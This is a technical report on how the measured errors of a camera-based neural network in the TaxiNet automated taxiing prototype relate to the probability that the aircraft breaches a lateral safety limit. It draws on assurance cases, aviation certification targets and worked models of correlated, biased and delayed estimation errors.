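# Linking a learned component's error to the probability that a system breaches a safety limit

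## The taxiing problem and the terms of the argument

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that an engineer wrote down. In vehicles it is usually a neural network that reads camera images. Engineers measure its errors by running it on images for which they know the right answer. But a regulator deciding whether the vehicle may operate needs to know the probability that the vehicle will pass a physical limit, such as the edge of a road or a runway. Deriving that probability from the measured errors is an open problem in safety engineering. Several research groups have worked on it using the same example, an aircraft that steers itself along the ground by camera.

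Taxiing is an aircraft's movement on the ground under its own power, mostly between gate and runway. Boeing (2025) attributes more than 10% of commercial airplane fatalities to ground operations, which include taxiing. Earlier that year, its engineers tried an automatic taxi function on a single-engine Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California, while the pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the company also has a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency on the rules such a function would have to meet, and that the project included demonstrations at NASA's Ames Research Center. In the design Boeing describes for the project, a learned subsystem detects and classifies objects and ground markings. A separate control subsystem then operates the nosewheel steering,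 thrust and brakes while a pilot supervises.

Airbus ran similar trials with its three-year Optimate demonstrator, which finished in 2026 after 500 hours on the tarmac (Comoglio, *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, 2026). In June 2026, Airbus said its related camera-based landing aid was still in research and far from certification (Airbus, 2026).

### The taxiing system

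The academic work centres on TaxiNet, an older prototype that Boeing developed for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, two of whom worked at Boeing, call it a simple prototype not intended for deployment.

TaxiNet works in a cycle that engineers call a closed loop. A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes an image of the pavement, and the network uses it to estimate two quantities. The first is the lateral offset, the aircraft's true sideways distance from the centreline (papers on TaxiNet call it the actual cross-track error). The network's output for this distance is the offset estimate. The second quantity is the heading error, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional, hand-written controller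 converts both estimates into a steering command. The aircraft turns and rolls forward, and the camera takes the next image from the new position, so each estimate affects the next image.

The estimation error is the offset estimate minus the true lateral offset. Offsets to the right of the centreline are positive, so an error of +0.5 m means the network places the aircraft half a metre further right than it is.

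In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), the controller is a single line of arithmetic. Write $y$ for the lateral offset, $\theta$ for the heading error, and $\hat y$ and $\hat\theta$ for the network's estimates of them. The steering angle $\phi$ is

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat y - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

and over a short time step $\Delta t$ the aircraft moves according to

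$$y \leftarrow y + v\,\Delta t\,\sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t\,\tan\phi$$

where $v$ is the speed, 5 m/s in that study, and $L$ is the distance between the nose wheel and the main wheels. The steering formula contains only estimates. Apart from the steering angle, the motion equations contain only true values. An estimation error therefore reaches the aircraft through $\phi$ and by no other route, and it needs time to become a sideways displacement. At 5 m/s with a steady heading error of 2 degrees, the aircraft moves sideways by about 17 cm a second and takes more than eleven seconds to drift from the centreline to an offset of 2 m. With a heading error of 10 degrees it takes a little over two seconds. The camera in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) takes one image a second at the same speed,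 so the slow drift leaves eleven chances to correct the steering and the fast one leaves two.

Researchers have put very different networks into this loop. The one in the stress-testing study reads images shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels and has only 32 units in its hidden layers, partly so that verification software can analyse it quickly. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) describe a much larger network, which reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and has on the order of 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. (They presented this study at a conference in 2019, and this report dates it to that year from here on.) *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) divides the safe range of offsets into five bands and the safe range of headings into three, and its network outputs a band, whereas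 the others output a distance or an angle. An engineer can learn nothing about one of these networks from another's error rate, even though the aircraft and the task are nearly the same.

### Assurance cases, properties and measures

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in stated conditions. A safety case is an assurance case that concerns only safety. Asaadi, Denney and Pai note that regulators have already accepted safety cases for new kinds of aviation when the regulations did not yet exist or were still being developed. A learned taxiing function also lacks finished regulations.

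The international ISO/IEC standard for assurance cases requires a top-level claim about a property of the system, a systematic argument for that claim through levels of subordinate claims, and the evidence and explicit assumptions that support the argument. The 2022 edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering*, has separate categories for context, claims, evidence and the inferences that join them. Because the ISO/IEC standard sets no requirements for the quality of these parts, a case can comply fully even if one of its inferences is weak. For a learned component, the weak inference tends to be the one from claims about the component to claims about the system.

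Asaadi and colleagues use the term "assurance property" for a claim about a component or system that can be true or false, such as "the lateral offset stays under 2 m". An assurance measure is the probability or distribution that expresses how far the property is believed to hold. For the 2 m claim, the natural measure is the probability that the claim is true. Its complement is the exceedance probability, the chance that the offset passes the limit, either at one chosen instant or at any time during a run. The probability for a whole run can be much higher than for one instant, because a long taxi contains many instants. An assurance case then compares the exceedance probability, or a probability of harm that follows from it, with a safety target. This target is the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event per flight, hour or operation.

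### Three linked claims

The argument for the taxiing aircraft has three levels, which Asaadi and colleagues set out in 2019. Asaadi, Denney and Pai gave the two system claims definite thresholds in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020).

| Level | Assurance property | Assurance measure |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The offset estimate is close to the true lateral offset | The distribution of the estimation error |
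| System reliability | The lateral offset stays under 2 m on either side | The probability that it does |
| System safety | The aircraft does not leave the side of the pavement | The probability that the offset stays under half the pavement width throughout the taxi |

Reliability here means that the system does its job, and safety means that it does no harm. An aircraft 2.5 m from the centreline of a wide runway has failed at its job but harmed nobody. The 2 m claim is also a testable version of the vaguer claim that the aircraft follows the centreline. The 2 m figure is a choice. Asaadi and colleagues' industrial partner took its performance objectives from practising professional pilots, while Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues a requirement of 1.5 m.

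The step from the aircraft's offset to its leaving the pavement is close to a deduction. An aircraft that starts near the centreline of a wide runway must pass 2 m from the centreline before it can leave the side, so the probability of leaving the pavement is at most the probability of passing 2 m at some point in the run, which must be calculated over the whole run rather than for a single instant.

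The deduction also depends on where the offset is measured. Asaadi and colleagues measure it at the nose wheel, but the main wheels stand further out, so one of them leaves the pavement before the nose wheel is half a pavement width from the centreline. The safety threshold should therefore be half the pavement width minus the wheel spacing, with an allowance for the aircraft's angle.

The inequality may also be far too cautious, since many aircraft that pass 2 m would recover. An engineer who wants credit for those recoveries has to show what happens after the breach. Asaadi and colleagues based a look-ahead of about two seconds on how long their aircraft would take to run off the side after passing 2 m. A run-time monitor, which checks the system during operation and can trigger slowing, stopping or a fallback, would have only about that long to detect the breach and act.

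Even a perfect argument about the offset covers only part of safety on the ground. An aircraft can stay on the centreline and still hit an obstacle or run off the end of the runway, so those hazards need separate arguments.

**From accuracy to the offset.** No such inequality holds between the component claim and the reliability claim. The network can be badly wrong on a single image without consequence, because the aircraft hardly moves before the network makes a better estimate from the next image. The network can also be right on every image while the aircraft is outside the limit, perhaps because the aircraft started there or because the controller responds too slowly. Accuracy supports the reliability claim only in combination with several other facts about the system.

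The controller and the aircraft must behave well when the estimates are correct. Fremont and colleagues checked this in a flight simulator. They ran more than 4,000 random trials of 30 seconds each, with the aircraft starting up to 8 m from the centreline, and required it to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the trials and left the runway in 9.1%. The researchers then replayed the failing cases with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates, and the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused the failures. The replay tested those cases only at zero error, so it does not establish how large an error the loop can tolerate, which a component requirement has to state.

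The errors in use must also resemble the errors the engineers measured. The measurements therefore have to cover the whole operating domain, which is the set of weather, light, place and speed conditions for which the system is approved. A difference between the conditions of measurement and the conditions of use is called a distribution shift. Asaadi and colleagues trained their 2019 network on images from clear days at noon, so an overcast afternoon or a foggy morning is a distribution shift.

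The aircraft's position matters as much as the weather. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), the network's error varies with the aircraft's offset and heading, and some failures occur because the camera is on the right wing and has unequal views of the two sides of the centreline. The steering is particularly unsafe near the runway's edge, and success depends heavily on where along the runway the aircraft starts. A test set gathered mostly near the centreline would miss the worst of these failures. An early error can carry the aircraft into positions where the network is less accurate, and the test set's average error then understates the errors that follow.

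Last, the order of the errors in time must be favourable. Two networks can have the same histogram of estimation errors over a large set of images and still steer the aircraft differently. If the error changes sign from image to image, the steering corrections largely cancel. If it keeps the same sign for ten seconds at a stretch, the aircraft follows a line off the centreline. In 2019 Asaadi and colleagues called the property that the histogram misses stability, and listed it separately from accuracy. They defined it as the drift in the network's estimates over a sequence of images from a moving aircraft, but for reasons of space they quantified only accuracy.

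### Where the question came from

In their 2019 study, Asaadi and colleagues modelled the network's error as a distribution that changes from image to image. They observed that an assurance case can connect a component to its system through linked properties and measures. However, they said the uncertainty in the predicted estimation error had yet to be related to the probability that the true lateral offset stays within a threshold during taxi operations. They added that assurance ultimately matters at the system level.

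In 2020, Asaadi and colleagues wrote that the aircraft can still violate the 2 m claim even if the network accurately estimates the offset. The 2019 error model does not account for time, and it applies equally whether or not the aircraft has already passed the limit. For example, if the aircraft is 3 m from the centreline and the network outputs 3 m, the estimation error is zero but the aircraft is 1 m outside the limit.

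In 2020 they modeled the whole system as it moves through time, with probabilities fitted to simulated taxi runs. The model gives an offset probability while the aircraft is taxiing, but it no longer uses the 2019 error distribution as an input. They found that computing this distribution from images required too much computation, so they replaced it with a classifier that maps each image directly to probabilities for the true offset. They now had a usable estimate of the system probability, but they still had no rule for deriving it from the network's measured errors.

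## Stating the system claim as a probability

Deriving a system probability from measured errors requires a precise claim about the system. One usable claim is that, in daylight on a dry runway at up to 5 m/s, the probability that the lateral offset exceeds 2 m at any time during a taxi is at most 1 in 1,000. This claim specifies a limit (2 m), an exposure (one whole taxi), a probability (1 in 1,000) and an operating domain (daylight, dry runway, speeds up to 5 m/s). Changing any of the four makes a different claim, and the probabilities can differ by a factor of a thousand.

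### The limit

The 2 m limit that Asaadi and colleagues set with pilots' advice is a performance limit. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses a TaxiNet system against two limits that an industrial partner derived from the taxiway's dimensions. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline, because beyond that it is off the taxiway. Its heading error must stay within 35 degrees, because it is difficult to manoeuvre from a sharper angle.

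An aircraft that weaves 5 m to each side breaches the 2 m limit on every taxi but may never breach the 8 m limit. Neither offset limit accounts for heading. At 5 m/s and 35 degrees, an aircraft moves sideways at almost 2.9 m/s, so it can be exactly on the centreline and still be less than three seconds from the edge. A claim about safety at the edge therefore needs to cover both offset and heading. In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model, a run ends when it first breaches either the 8 m limit or the heading limit, so the probability they calculate for the 8 m limit excludes runs that ended at the heading limit. The chance of any breach is the sum of the two probabilities.

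In CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), the aviation authorities of Brazil, Canada, the European Union and the United States agreed that an excursion begins when any landing gear leaves the runway or taxiway. They rejected an advisory group's proposal for a milder rating when one main gear stays on the pavement, because nobody can be sure of steering or braking an aircraft that is partly off the pavement. Under this definition, if engineers measure the offset at the nose wheel, the 8 m limit needs the same reduction for wheel spacing as the runway threshold.

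### One instant or a whole run

Asaadi and colleagues report that, at one moment of a simulated taxi, their model gave a probability of about 95% that the aircraft was within 2 m of the centreline. This probability is a degree of belief, given the latest image and estimates, and part of the remaining 5% is uncertainty about where the aircraft is. Even a figure of 95% at every instant would not give the probability that the aircraft stays within 2 m for the whole run.

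Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate the whole-run probability directly. Each step of their model consists of an estimate, a steering action and a movement. The model has error states from which the aircraft never returns, so the probability of being in an error state at the last step is the probability of having reached one at any time. This probability can only increase with the number of steps, so it is hard to interpret without the length of the run. To compare it with a target per flight, an engineer must also know how much taxiing one step represents.

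When only the probabilities for single instants are available, they still put bounds on the run. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the aircraft is outside the limit at step $t$ of a run of $N$ steps. Then

$$\max_t\, p_t \;\le\; \Pr(\text{outside at some step}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t .$$

The lower bound holds because a run that is outside at a particular step is outside at some step. The upper bound holds because adding the probabilities counts every bad run at least once. Neither bound requires the steps to be independent.

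A 10-minute taxi has about 1,800 steps at the 0.33-second step length that Asaadi and colleagues use. If the chance of being outside the limit is one in a million at each step, the chance of going outside at some point in the taxi is at least one in a million and at most 1.8 in 1,000. If the steps were independent, the chance would be almost exactly the upper bound.

They are not independent. An aircraft 2.3 m from the centreline will very probably still be outside the 2 m limit a third of a second later, so the bad steps come in groups, and each group is one excursion. The sum, 0.0018, is the expected number of bad steps per taxi. If an excursion lasts $m$ steps on average, the expected number of excursions is

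$$\frac{N p}{m} = \frac{1{,}800 \times 10^{-6}}{9} = 2 \times 10^{-4}$$

for $m = 9$, or about three seconds outside the limit each time. The probability of at least one excursion cannot be higher than the expected number, so it is at most 2 in 10,000. It is lower if several excursions tend to occur in the same taxi, as they might on a foggy morning.

Dividing by nine requires evidence about how long excursions last. Excursions are rare in a good system, so an engineer will have little data for estimating their average length, and an estimate that is too long makes the system look safer than it is. An engineer with poor data should assume that excursions are short. Assuming that each lasts one step gives the earlier bound of 1.8 in 1,000. The size of the step also matters, because an aircraft can cross the limit and return between two checks. At 5 m/s and a heading error of 10 degrees, it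 moves sideways by nearly 0.3 m in one step, and a slightly tighter limit can allow for that.

### Severity and the safety target

Aviation regulators set the acceptable probability of an event by the severity of its effects. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the scale for transport aeroplanes, the class that includes airliners, in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The scale applies to taxiing as well as flight.

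| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ |

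According to *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European advisory text, regulators derived the figure for catastrophic conditions by dividing a total acceptable risk of $10^{-7}$ equally among the conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. This left $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for each. A target therefore applies to one harmful condition, and the combined probability of everything that can cause that condition must stay within it. If the condition is "the aircraft leaves the side of the taxiway", the target covers steering and brake failures as well as the network's errors.

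The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines, each "on the order of" the stated value, and they do not replace engineering judgement. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable the failure is.

CATA links the severity of an aircraft leaving the side of the pavement to its speed. An excursion at 30 knots or less is at least major, one between 30 and 60 knots is at least hazardous, and one above 60 knots is catastrophic. The 5 m/s in the taxiing studies is about 10 knots, so the minimum rating is major and the target is $10^{-5}$. This rating was disputed, and an earlier FAA policy normally classed an uncontrolled excursion below about 30 knots as hazardous, which would make the target a hundred times stricter. CATA still regards any excursion as potentially catastrophic and tells applicants not to rely on speed alone.

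If a condition can occur only in certain phases of a flight, such as taxiing, the FAA requires the developer to apply the "per flight hour" number per flight. The limit for the taxiing aircraft is therefore $10^{-5}$ per flight, however long it then spends in the air. The developer may not spread the risk over a four-hour flight and accept $4 \times 10^{-5}$ per flight.

In the worked example, the aircraft's one-in-a-million probability is per step, so it can't be compared directly with the target of $10^{-5}$. If the limit is the pavement edge, the bound for one taxi is 2 in 10,000, which is twenty times too high to show that the system meets the target, and a normal flight has a taxi at each end. Without evidence on how long excursions last, the bound is 180 times too high.

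Breaching a 2 m limit on a wide runway is probably minor at worst, and the same aircraft's probability of doing so in a single taxi is within $10^{-3}$, provided the nine-step average is correct. To establish the pavement claim at $10^{-5}$, the developer must also show that at most one in a hundred of these breaches ends off the pavement.

Severity also depends on what the pilot is doing. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) keeps the minor rating for the loss of a warning about no-entry signs because pilots still look for the signs themselves. The sign detector's target is $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. A system that steers the aircraft cannot have the same rating unless a pilot is watching and has time to correct the steering.

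### The operating domain

A probability is an average over some set of conditions, and a developer can improve the average by choosing easy conditions. Suppose 1% of taxis take place in fog, and the chance of leaving the pavement is 1 in 1,000 in fog and 1 in 1,000,000 otherwise. The average is about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, which is close to the major target, but the risk in fog is a hundred times the target.

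The FAA limits this kind of averaging. If an aircraft is designed for a particular condition, such as flight by instruments in cloud, the analyst should usually give that condition a probability of 1. However, the FAA publishes accepted probabilities for some conditions, and applicants can propose others if they have valid data. CATA follows the same principle for wind. An analysis of runway excursions must include a crosswind of at least 10 knots, and stronger winds are treated as aggravating conditions with their own probabilities.

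For a camera system, the list of conditions has to cover much more than wind. Asaadi and colleagues varied the weather and time of day in their simulator and counted how often the network's estimate showed a breach of the 2 m limit when the aircraft was actually outside it. For a network trained on clear and overcast afternoons, this rate was between 85% and 95% in three morning tests. For another network of the same design, trained only in clear weather, the rate was 1% under an overcast sky at 12:15. It was still only 20% on a clear day at 11:45, so limiting the domain to "clear weather" would not have excluded that network's failures.

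The claim should also state the starting position. Păsăreanu and colleagues start every run on the centreline with the aircraft pointing straight ahead, whereas Fremont and colleagues started some runs 8 m from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the images the network receives in operation come from the same fixed distribution as the test images. Their probability holds only under both assumptions, so it doesn't cover a system that hands control to the network in the middle of a turn.

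### The precedent of automatic landing

Regulators already accept a claim of this form for a system without machine learning. Automatic landing systems guide an aircraft to the runway, traditionally by radio beam. Even when the system is working perfectly, the touchdown point varies with wind, weight and small errors in the beam. The landing rules are therefore a closer model for the taxiing claim than the severity scale, which regulators built around failures. A network that misjudges an offset may have nothing broken in it, although Pai chooses to count every incorrect output as a failure.

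The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the lateral limit in *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022). The outboard landing gear must not touch down more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m wide runway, which leaves 1.5 m of pavement outside the wheel. The acceptable probability of exceeding this limit is $10^{-6}$ when all the variables follow their expected distributions, and $10^{-5}$ when one variable is at its most adverse value and the others vary normally. The same probabilities apply to touching down less than 60 m beyond the start of the runway. For a bank angle at which a wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels, the acceptable probabilities are ten times lower, at $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$.

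Requiring both numbers prevents a developer from offsetting one bad condition, such as fog, with many good ones, because the system must also pass with that condition at its worst. EASA also applies the $10^{-6}$ average across all the runways the aircraft might use, and lets the developer use $10^{-5}$ as the criterion for one particular runway, whose slope and beam are known. A taxiing claim could take the same form, with one probability averaged over the approved airports and another for the airport with the most faded centreline.

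Touchdown is easier to analyze than taxiing because it happens only once per landing. The probability of breaching the limit at that instant is the probability for the whole exposure, so there is no need to work out how long excursions last. EASA notes that a system that also steers the aircraft along the runway after landing may need additional analysis.

Developers demonstrate the landing probabilities mainly by simulation and use flight tests, typically about 100 landings, to check the simulation. From 100 landings without a breach, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of a breach is below about 3%. Demonstrating $10^{-6}$ directly would take about three million landings without a breach. Simulation can demonstrate probabilities this low because EASA publishes acceptable models of the wind and specifies the characteristics of the landing beam. A developer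 of a camera system would need an equally trusted model of how the pavement looks to the camera in every approved condition.

The rules for Category III landings, which take place in very poor visibility, go further by connecting a sensor's error to the physical limit. Under EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.115 Performance demonstration* (2022), a developer can consider every size of navigation error. For each size, the probability that the error goes undetected and puts the aircraft outside the safe landing area must be below $10^{-5}$. The critical errors may well be medium-sized, because small errors move the aircraft very little and large ones are easier to detect. A taxiing network's offset error would need the same treatment, but it affects the aircraft through many successive steering commands before any wheel reaches the edge.

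## How the steering loop changes the effect of an error

One line of arithmetic is enough to show why the distribution of estimation errors does not fix the probability of passing a limit. Let $y_t$ be the lateral offset at step $t$ and $e_t$ the estimation error, so the offset estimate is $y_t + e_t$. At each step, the controller moves the aircraft back by a fraction $k$ of the estimated offset:

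$$y_{t+1} = y_t - k\,(y_t + e_t) = a\,y_t - k\,e_t, \qquad a = 1-k .$$

Suppose, as an example not based on any real aircraft, that $k = 0.1$, the limit is 2 m, and the error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s = 1$ m. The error then exceeds 2 m in either direction on 4.6% of images, whatever order the errors come in.

### The same errors in a different order

Applying the equation repeatedly gives the offset in terms of past errors. Once the starting position no longer matters,

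$$y_t = -k\,(e_{t-1} + a\,e_{t-2} + a^2 e_{t-3} + \dots).$$

The weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and they add up to 1. The offset is therefore a weighted average of recent errors with the sign reversed. About two-thirds of the weight falls on the last ten errors.

If the errors are independent, they largely cancel. The variance of the offset is $k^2 s^2/(1-a^2) = 0.053$ m², so its standard deviation is 0.23 m. The 2 m limit is 8.7 standard deviations away.

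Now suppose that each error has correlation $r$ with the one before: it equals $r$ times the previous error plus fresh noise, with $s$ unchanged. Let $V$ be the long-run variance of the offset and $C$ the covariance between the offset and the error at the same step. The model gives two equations,

$$V = a^2 V + k^2 s^2 - 2akC, \qquad C = r\,(aC - k s^2),$$

and solving the second for $C$ and substituting it into the first gives

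$$V = \frac{k^2 s^2\,(1+ar)}{(1-a^2)(1-ar)} .$$

If the error $e$ stays constant within a run but varies between runs, the offset settles at $-e$ in each run. Over many runs, the settled offset therefore has the same 1 m standard deviation as the error.

| Errors within a run | Standard deviation of the offset | Probability of being outside 2 m at one instant |
|---|---|---|
| Independent ($r = 0$) | 0.23 m | $3 \times 10^{-18}$ |
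| Correlation 0.5 | 0.37 m | $8 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Correlation 0.9 | 0.71 m | 0.5% |
| Constant within a run | 1.00 m | 4.6% |

All four rows have the same histogram of errors, but raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 multiplies the probability by almost 30 billion. Relying on the figure in the first row therefore requires very strong evidence that the errors are independent.

The ranking changes when the measure is a breach at any point in a taxi instead of at a single instant. When the error has a correlation of 0.9, the aircraft spends an average of 8.5 of the 1,800 steps outside the limit. An excursion in this model lasts about eight steps, so there is roughly one per taxi, and a breach at some point is more likely than not. A constant error causes a breach in only 4.6% of taxis, although the aircraft then stays outside the limit until the end. An engineer who assumed a constant error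 to be cautious would get the highest probability of a breach at any one instant but greatly underestimate the probability of a breach during the taxi.

García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel (2020) describe a related problem in navigation in *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure*. A bound on the error distribution at one instant does not carry over to systems that combine measurements over time, and assuming the longest correlation time does not always give a safe variance. If the correlation time is known only to lie between $\tau_{\min}$ and $\tau_{\max}$, they assume $\sqrt{\tau_{\min}\tau_{\max}}$ and multiply the error variance by $\sqrt{\tau_{\max}/\tau_{\min}}$. For a range of 10 to 100 seconds, this means a correlation time of about 32 seconds and 3.2 times the variance.

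### Bias and noise

Engineers call the lasting part of an error bias and the fluctuating part noise. The boundary between them depends on how quickly the vehicle responds. In the one-line model, an error $E$ that lasts $n$ steps moves an aircraft that starts on the centreline by $E(1-0.9^n)$. To push it 2 m, an error must be 20 m if it lasts one step, 3.1 m if it lasts ten, and 2.1 m if it lasts 30.

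Gentler steering reduces the effect of independent errors. The probability that they put the aircraft outside the limit is $3 \times 10^{-18}$ with $k = 0.1$ and about $5 \times 10^{-4}$ with $k = 0.5$. So the same network with the same errors can be safe with one controller and unsafe with another.

No value of $k$ removes bias. The controller stops correcting when the estimate is zero, which with a constant error of +1 m is 1 m to the left of the centreline. The aircraft that Asaadi and colleagues studied has a controller that also responds to the accumulated estimate and to the estimate's rate of change. Responding to the accumulated estimate brings the estimate to zero but not the true offset, and responding to the rate of change amplifies noise. Correcting a constant error requires information from outside the loop, such as a second sensor with different weaknesses.

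Two systems can have similar average error sizes but different biases. In *Autonomous UAV Landing on a Heaving Platform Using Gated Recurrent Unit Prediction* (2026), a drone predicts when a moving platform will reach its highest point. The mean absolute height error was 10.0 cm with external motion-capture cameras and 10.9 cm with the drone's own vision. But the mean signed errors were 1.6 cm and 6.5 cm, so the bias was about four times as large with the drone's own vision.

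Duration matters even more in a real vehicle, because a steering error first turns the vehicle, and the new heading then carries it sideways. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, derive the sideways displacement of a car from a constant steering error $\Delta\delta$ that lasts $T$ seconds:

$$y(T) = \frac{v^2 T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta ,$$

where $v$ is the speed and $L$ the wheelbase. Doubling the duration quadruples the displacement. At 20 mph, their simulated car uses up its entire 67 cm of room within the lane if the steering is wrong by 0.84 degrees for 1.85 seconds.

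Ghalan and colleagues first judged their steering networks by the single worst image. This test rejected networks that drove cleanly and ranked two cases in the wrong order. They then averaged the change in steering caused by fog or darkness over the whole lap. This average matched every driving result on a simulated highway, but not on a second road. There, one network's average was 69% of the tolerance in fog and 37% in low sun, yet the car left its lane on every lap. They attribute these failures to larger errors at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, but both conditions were at full strength on those laps. The averaging may be at fault, because a long error to the left can cancel a long error to the right over a whole lap. Averaging over a window about as long as the vehicle's response time would avoid this.

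### A bound that needs no statistics

One result holds for errors in any order. Suppose the error is never larger than $b$ in size, the offset starts within $b$ of the centreline, and $k$ is between 0 and 1. Then

$$|y_{t+1}| = |a\,y_t - k\,e_t| \;\le\; a\,|y_t| + k\,|e_t| \;\le\; ab + kb = b .$$

The same argument applies at every later step, so the offset never exceeds $b$, even if the errors are biased, correlated or chosen by an adversary. No smaller bound is possible, because a constant error of $b$ brings the offset arbitrarily close to $-b$.

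Under the bound, if the aircraft starts within 2 m, the probability that its offset exceeds 2 m at any time in a run is at most the probability that the network's error exceeds 2 m at any time in that run. For the constant error, the bound is 4.6%, which is the exact probability of a breach. For independent errors, the bound is useless because an error above 2 m is practically certain among 1,800 images, while the true probability of a breach is about $5 \times 10^{-15}$. An engineer who uses the bound doesn't have to prove anything about the correlation between errors, but needs a network that almost never makes a large error.

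### What the model leaves out

**Errors that depend on position.** A network that always outputs zero has an error of at most 20 cm on a test set gathered within 20 cm of the centreline, but it never corrects the aircraft. If a network instead reports half the true offset plus a constant error $c$, the aircraft settles at an offset of $-2c$, twice the size of the constant error. If $c$ has a standard deviation of 1 m between runs, the aircraft ends up more than 2 m from the centreline in 32% of runs, compared with 4.6% if the network reported the full offset plus $c$. TaxiNet's errors near the runway edge are unusually large when the aircraft points away from the centreline. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, note that perception error in practice often depends strongly on the system's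 state, for example because motion blur increases with speed.

The bounded-error proof fails once heading is included, because an aircraft that is at offset $b$ and already pointing outward will pass $b$ even if every later estimate is perfect. Errors in the heading estimate also move the aircraft. In the TaxiNet steering formula, with offsets in metres and angles in degrees, the steering returns to neutral when $0.74\,\hat y + 0.44\,\hat\theta = 0$. A constant heading-estimate error of 1 degree therefore shifts the aircraft by 0.59 m, even if the offset estimate is perfect. *Feasibility of Local Trajectory Planning for Level-2+ Semi-autonomous Driving without Absolute Localization* (2023) found a similar effect in a driving simulation, where a constant error of 2.29 degrees per second in the measured turning rate pushed the car almost onto the lane boundary and an error of 5.73 degrees per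 second pushed it across.

Delay alone can make the offset grow without limit, even with no estimation error. In the one-line model, this happens when the estimates are 16 steps old, and the offset swings from side to side as it grows. A much shorter delay matters in a faster loop. In *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026), a drone's estimate of its vertical speed lagged by about 0.49 seconds. Shifting the record to remove the lag eliminated 91% of the error variance, so almost all of what looked like noise in a histogram was due to delay. Averaging over more images would have increased the lag.

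A real aircraft can move only a limited distance sideways in one step. This limits the effect of a single very inaccurate estimate, but it also slows recovery from a large offset. The variance formula no longer holds under this limit, but the bounded-error proof does, because a smaller correction in the same direction is equivalent to a smaller $k$ for that step.

Glare can affect the offset and heading estimates at once, and it can also affect a second camera facing the same way. Averaging the estimates from two cameras halves the variance of independent errors but does not reduce an error they share. Worn paint stays in the same place, so a hundred taxi runs past the same worn patch are not a hundred independent tests.

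### Evidence that errors persist

Fremont and colleagues traced several of TaxiNet's failures to causes that persist across many consecutive images. On clear afternoons, performance fluctuated as the aircraft's shadow moved across the camera's view, and the fluctuations disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator. The aircraft also veered completely off the runway in runs that started between about 1,350 m and 1,500 m along it, where another runway crosses and obscures the markings. Retraining on new images removed the dependence on time of day and cloud but not the failure at the crossing. Even with a network trained with extra images from around the crossing, the aircraft typically strayed several metres there.

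*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* describes a case in which the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it and off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking in the image, the aircraft taxied successfully. It also succeeded from the same start at night, when the marking was dim. From a different start, darkness hid the centreline, and the aircraft left the runway at night but not in the morning. The combination of place and lighting caused these errors, so the average error at night or on that runway would not reveal them.

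The causes of failure also vary between studies. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) reports that the aircraft's evening shadow had no significant effect on TaxiNet, but brightly lit runway markings still caused failures. Causes found for one network suggest what to test in the next, but that network still needs to be tested.

All these taxiing results come from simulation. In real traffic recordings, errors persist in a related task, predicting where other vehicles will go. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) found that prediction errors in three datasets switched between a low and a high level. The high level typically began with an event such as another car cutting in, and lasted several steps. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production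 Vehicles* (2025) also found a constant offset of 21 cm from the lane centre, plus an offset that grew with road curvature. These offsets are for the whole car, so the controller may cause some of the error.

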